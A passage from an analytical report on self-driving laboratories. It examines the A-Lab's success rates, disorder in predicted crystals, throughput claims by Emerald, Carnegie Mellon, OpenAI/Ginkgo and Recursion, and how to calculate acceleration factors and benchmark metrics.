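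In the supplement, Szymanski and colleagues list earlier reports of the same or a related composition for 44 of the 57 targets; they found none for the other 13. The A-Lab made at least 32 of the 44 (73%) but at most four of the 13 (31%). The exact numbers depend on which targets were inconclusive.

The group of 13 is small, and the team may have searched harder for earlier reports of the compounds it claimed to have made. But a gap this large would be unsurprising, because an earlier report usually means someone has already shown that the compound, or a close relative, can be made. The A-Lab's success rate for compounds that nobody has made is therefore probably lower than its overall rate of 63%.

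### Disorder in other predicted compounds

The same problem could affect far larger sets of predictions. Google DeepMind's GNoME database contains up to 2.2 million crystals that the company predicted to be stable, and the A-Lab team checked its targets against the company's data. Leeman and colleagues note that the GNoME paper does not mention compositional disorder.

*Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) reports that only 0.73% of 50,000 GNoME structures were ordered versions of known disordered compounds. This is a minimum estimate of the share prone to disorder, because the search could only match disordered compounds already on record. The paper also cites recent predictive studies suggesting that most GNoME structures are prone to disorder.

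The share was far higher among the A-Lab's reported successes, at 24 of 36 by the critics' count. Its targets were mostly oxides and phosphates of fairly common elements, which chemists have explored thoroughly, so a related disordered compound was more likely to have been reported already.

Another approach is to calculate how much energy it takes to rearrange the atoms. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) did this for 23 GNoME structures and ten experimentally determined ones. The median was 0.0001 electronvolts per atom for the GNoME structures and 0.036 for the experimental ones. In 18 of the 23 GNoME structures, the arrangements were so close in energy that heat alone would be enough to mix the atoms at about room temperature. This was true of none of the experimental structures. But the researchers had picked GNoME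 structures that failed a plausibility test and contained chemically similar elements, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is across the database.

The review *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) advises against automatically calling a predicted ordered crystal new if it is related to a known disordered one. If the A-Lab team had screened its targets this way before the run, it would probably have flagged most of the 24 that the critics later identified.

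## How many experiments other laboratories run and what the extra experiments gain

The A-Lab averages 21 experiments a day, while other automated laboratories report figures in the thousands or millions. Those laboratories do different work and count it in different units, and few publish a failure rate.

### Emerald Cloud Lab

Scientists who use Emerald Cloud Lab ship their samples to the company and set up experiments through its software. According to Lab Manager's *This Lab Allows Scientists to Conduct Experiments Remotely at Any Time*, they can choose from about 200 kinds of instrument, and Emerald's staff run the experiments. Technicians do the steps that robots can't. Ireland (2022), in *What are Cloud Labs?*, reports that academic customers paid about $24,000 a month to run three processes, or "threads", at once, so a customer's throughput depends partly on how many threads it buys.

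Emerald Cloud Lab's *Publish Faster & Cheaper with a Cloud Lab* makes the company's basic claim, that a scientist processes 7,064 samples a year at Emerald and 2,220 in a traditional laboratory, a ratio of 3.2. The company's other claims are higher. In *The Fastest & Most Cost Effective Way for Startups*, a company with two scientists processes 46,620 samples a year through Emerald, 5.25 times the 8,880 it would process in its own laboratory with four technicians. The ratio falls to 3.9 for a company with nine scientists. *Science Can Take a Backseat to Labor* gives more than 50,000 samples per person per year and "documented" productivity gains of 300% to 700%. Toby Blackburn, Emerald's head of business development, told Lab Manager that individual scientists had become five to eight times more productive.

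Little published evidence supports these claims. Emerald offers "industry study data" on request for the first two comparisons. It cites no document for the "documented" gains, and no study accompanies Blackburn's figure. The start-up numbers look more like the output of a model than measurements, because each traditional figure is exactly 2,220 times the number of technicians, and the cloud figures are exactly 21, 35 and 70 times 2,220.

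The start-up comparison also counts labour unevenly. It removes the customer's technicians but doesn't add Emerald's, so it measures output per customer scientist rather than per person involved. Longer hours alone could still plausibly produce a threefold gain, because a week has 168 hours and an ordinary working week has about 40. *Infrastructure First* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar ratio for a water-quality testing robot in China, which moves at about human speed but completes 40 to 45 tests a day, compared with 12 to 15 for a skilled operator.

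In *Scientific Discovery at the Press of a Button*, Arias and Taylor, two users at Carnegie Mellon University, describe problems that such ratios leave out. They lost valuable samples at Emerald to software faults and mishandling by operators. When a result looked wrong, they often couldn't tell whether the chemistry, a machine or a person was the cause, and they had to repeat experiments more often than they would have in their own laboratory. Emerald also often had only one instrument for a given procedure, which limits how many samples can be processed in parallel. Arias and Taylor think cloud laboratories have great potential, but they ask the companies to publish benchmarks and give no failure rate themselves.

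### Carnegie Mellon's cloud laboratory

Carnegie Mellon nevertheless hired Emerald to build it a laboratory. The Guardian reports that staff and students had impressed the university with what they could do at Emerald, including one researcher who recreated years of PhD experiments in weeks. Repeating known experiments, however, is much quicker than working out which ones to do. Carnegie Mellon University (2021) planned to finish the $40 million laboratory in summer 2022, with more than 100 types of instrument and room for more than 100 complex experiments at once. Arias and Taylor later gave spring 2024 as the expected opening. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, refer to it as built.

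"More than 100 at once" describes capacity, and throughput also depends on how long each experiment takes. A laboratory running 100 experiments at once could complete 100 a day if each took a day, but only about 14 a day if each took a week.

In July 2026 the US National Science Foundation selected Carnegie Mellon University's AI Science Foundry for a national network of programmable laboratories, with up to $20 million over four years. The university's announcement, *Carnegie Mellon's AI Science Foundry Selected by NSF*, describes the Foundry as connecting more than 80 robotically controlled instruments across two cloud laboratories. The Emerald-built laboratory is presumably one of the two, but the announcement names neither. It also doesn't give the number of experiments completed, so it doesn't show how much of the planned capacity the university has used. The hope is that the Foundry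 will cut discovery times "from decades to years".

### What GPT-5 and Ginkgo achieved in six rounds

The OpenAI and Ginkgo project provides much better evidence, because its preprint describes real runs in detail. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, with the aim of lowering the cost per gram of a green fluorescent protein. Smith and colleagues ran six rounds in six months:

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What changed |
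|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no earlier results |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | It received results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Staff began adding ingredients it had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | It gained web access, analysis tools and the best published recipe; staff improved the DNA and cell extract |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same approach |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Staff selected designs with a new scoring guide |

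The mixtures in these rounds add up to 28,008, fewer than either published total (29,527 or 36,000), and the preprint doesn't explain the differences.

The main result is a 40% fall in cost, from $698 to $422 per gram. The $698 baseline is a recipe that another group published in August 2025. Smith and colleagues took its cost and output from that publication and did not run it alongside their own mixtures. They tested their $422 recipe in small tubes that people filled by hand, to match the baseline's conditions. In the robots' plates, where less oxygen reaches the mixture, the same recipe made less than a tenth as much protein per litre.

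The 40% comes from a new mixture that costs about 23% less per litre and makes 27% more protein. By a rough calculation from the published costs, more than 80% of the saving per litre comes from using less cell extract and DNA. The standard procedure fixed both at lower levels than the baseline recipe, so people appear to have chosen those levels. GPT-5 still had to find ingredients that gave a high output at those levels, but the improved extract and DNA may also have raised the output. The 40% is therefore a result of the whole project, and the share due to GPT-5 is unknown.

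Besides preparing and loading the materials, people wrote the robots' protocols and monitored the machines remotely. Two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. GPT-5 exceeded the permitted volume in one, and a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in the wells of the other. This 0.4% error rate covers only designs that had already passed an automatic check. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some failed that check. The preprint gives no failure rate for the robots.

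### Millions of experiments and a hundredfold speed-up

Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City, treats cells in plates with 1,536 wells, photographs them and analyses the images with AI. Scientific American reports that Recursion's robots can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week. If each well counts as one experiment, that is about 1,430 full plates. The article doesn't give the number for a typical week.

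Researchers at North Carolina State University instead increased the data from each experiment. Their earlier system pumped chemicals through a narrow channel, waited for the reaction to finish, and measured the product. The new one varies the mixture continuously and takes a reading every half second, so a ten-second reaction gives 20 data points instead of one. Nanowerk's *Researchers hit 'fast forward' on materials discovery with self-driving labs* (2025) reports at least ten times more data in the same time. But successive readings come from similar conditions, so 20 of them give the software less information than 20 unrelated experiments would.

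The A-Lab now "iterates at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher", according to Scientific American, which gives no baseline. If the A-Lab still tested 21 recipes a day, as it did in 2023, a person would be testing about one every five days. Liu and colleagues put the usual human rate at a few experiments a day. If a person tests three a day, the A-Lab's 2023 rate was about seven times faster. The A-Lab may have sped up since then, but it would need to test 300 recipes a day to be 100 times faster than that person.

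The claim could instead refer to the wait for an answer. The A-Lab's Gerbrand Ceder says in the same article that people lose interest when an answer takes three months. Getting it in a day would be about 90 times faster. But most of that gain would come from removing queues and idle time, since automation doesn't make powders react faster.

| Laboratory | Claim and unit | Demonstrated or maximum | Who reports it | Success or failure rate given |
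|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerald | 7,064 samples per scientist per year | Unclear | The company | None |
| Carnegie Mellon | More than 100 experiments at once | Planned maximum | The university | None |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | More than 36,000 mixtures in six months | Demonstrated | The two companies | Design errors in 2 of 480 plates |
| Recursion | Up to 2.2 million experiments a week | Maximum | Scientific American | None |
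| North Carolina State | At least 10 times more data than its earlier method | Demonstrated | The university, through Nanowerk | None |
| A-Lab, 2026 | About 100 times a person's speed | Unclear | Scientific American | None (63% of targets in the corrected 2023 results) |

### The acceleration factor

More experiments help only if they bring a result closer, and good choices can reduce the number needed. The acceleration factor measures this:

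acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs ÷ experiments the self-driving laboratory needs

If random sampling takes 60 experiments to find a mixture with a 90% yield and the software takes 10, the factor is 6, regardless of how long each experiment lasts.

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, a review by Adesiji and colleagues, found factors from 1.3 to 100 in the published literature, with a median of 6. Researchers had tried to benchmark performance in only about 40% of the 111 studies it examined. Those with poor results may also have been less likely to publish a factor, so 6 could be too high for the whole field.

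The review's table has 33 factors, and only seven come from experiments carried out for the comparison. Most of the others come from replaying a search on existing data. The usual reference method was random sampling, which is easy to repeat but is a weak stand-in for a chemist. (By the same measure, the A-Lab's ARROWS3 algorithm had a factor of about 2 in its test on the superconductor YBCO.)

Few studies directly compare the software with people. In one simple search for the best synthesis temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed ten. A harder test compared software with 50 expert chemists in choosing reaction conditions. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the software had overtaken them by the 15th. Within 50 experiments, the software found the best conditions in the dataset, which none of the chemists found.

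The factor also depends on the result used as the target, so it means little unless that target is stated. In one study of 3D-printed structures, which tested the software against an evenly spaced grid of designs, the factor was 18 for reaching the grid's best result and 56 for reaching the software's best result.

### When speed and choice multiply

The time a search takes is the number of experiments divided by the throughput. The overall speed-up is therefore

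speed-up = acceleration factor × (laboratory's throughput ÷ reference method's throughput)

If a reference method needs 60 experiments and runs three a day, it takes 20 days. A self-driving laboratory that needs ten experiments and runs 15 a day, one after another, finishes in 16 hours. It is 30 times faster because it needs one-sixth as many experiments and runs them at five times the rate.

This works only if the laboratory achieves both figures in the same run. Suppose it reaches 15 experiments a day by heating 15 samples together overnight. The software then gets results only once a day and might need three batches, or 45 experiments, to find the same mixture. The throughput is unchanged, but the acceleration factor falls to 1.3 and the speed-up to 6.7. The dye-mixing robots at Argonne showed the same trade-off between large batches and learning.

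Both ratios must also use the same reference method. Multiplying a factor of 6 over random sampling by a laboratory's speed advantage over a chemist would be wrong, because chemists don't choose experiments at random. If the chemist needed 13 experiments where the software needed 10, a laboratory with five times the chemist's throughput would be 6.5 times as fast. Using the factor of 6 would wrongly give 30.

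Running many experiments can reduce the advantage of having software choose them. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* found that the software's lead over random sampling, measured by the best result after equal numbers of experiments, usually peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then shrank. A random search that covers enough of the possibilities will also find good ones. The software therefore helps most when a laboratory can run few experiments or has many variables to adjust.

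### Seven things to report

Volk and Abolhasani's 2024 proposal would make such calculations easier to check. NC State University's *Do AI-driven Chemistry Labs Actually Work?* lists the seven metrics they want every paper on a self-driving laboratory to include. The OpenAI and Ginkgo preprint covers most of them in some form, though it doesn't present them as a set:

| Metric | What it measures | In the OpenAI and Ginkgo preprint |
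|---|---|---|
| Degree of autonomy | How much guidance the system needs | Describes the work people did |
| Operational lifetime | How long it runs without help | Not given |
| Throughput | How quickly it completes experiments | 480 plates in six months |
| Experimental precision | How repeatable the results are | Typical variation of 17% between copies, after staff improved the solutions |
| Material usage | How much each experiment consumes | 20 microlitres per mixture |
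| Accessible parameter space | Which variables it can change | Lists the ingredients and limits |
| Optimisation efficiency | How its search compares with a baseline | No comparison with another search method |

There is no way to calculate an acceleration factor for GPT-5 because no random search or human team used the same robots for comparison. The published recipe is a baseline for cost, but not for the number of experiments another method would have needed to beat it.

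The evidence on wider adoption is indirect, but the field evidently hasn't settled on a standard. The 40% benchmarking rate covers only one of the seven metrics, and some of those studies appeared before the proposal. *Return on Experiment* (2026) describes current practice as focused on outcomes, such as the best yield or the number of experiments needed to reach a target. It proposes another metric, the information gained divided by the cost, under which a failed experiment that rules something out would still count.

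### Throughput or ideas

Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, doubts that more experiments alone will produce major discoveries. His start-up builds AI for scientific reasoning, so he has a commercial interest in the question. He told Scientific American that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize are "intelligence-limited", and that most Nobel-winning work in biology connected areas that had been separate. He said brute force would produce a slightly better drug but not the next breakthrough. Tobias and Wahab similarly argue that laboratory robots almost never do anything a person couldn't, so progress depends mainly on the thinking behind the experiments.

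OpenAI says iteration, the repeated cycle of testing and revising, is the bottleneck in much of life science. Single biological experiments are noisy, and the company argues that running many of them separates real patterns from chance. Ceder adds that people who get answers quickly stay engaged and ask different questions, which, if true, means higher throughput can also improve their ideas.

Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, says his field fails 90% of the time. He thinks it can either run far more experiments at the same failure rate or build better models of disease so that fewer fail. His institute favours the second approach. If failures are independent, ten times as many experiments should give ten times as many successes. But if most experiments fail because they rely on the same wrong model of a disease, repeating them faster will mainly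 produce more failures. Ringeisen doesn't dismiss scale, though, and points to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which depended on a large and carefully chosen set of experimental data.

Beam's argument is about rare breakthroughs, while most self-driving laboratories try to improve something they can already measure. More experiments clearly help with that kind of work, but they explain only part of the improvement. In the GPT-5 project, performance jumped in round 4, which tested fewer than half as many mixtures as round 1. The model had just gained the published recipe and better tools, and the staff had improved the materials. Because these changes happened together, the results don't show how much each contributed.

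Arias and Taylor note that much academic research consists of small or tightly focused projects, which have little use for hundreds of experiments in parallel.
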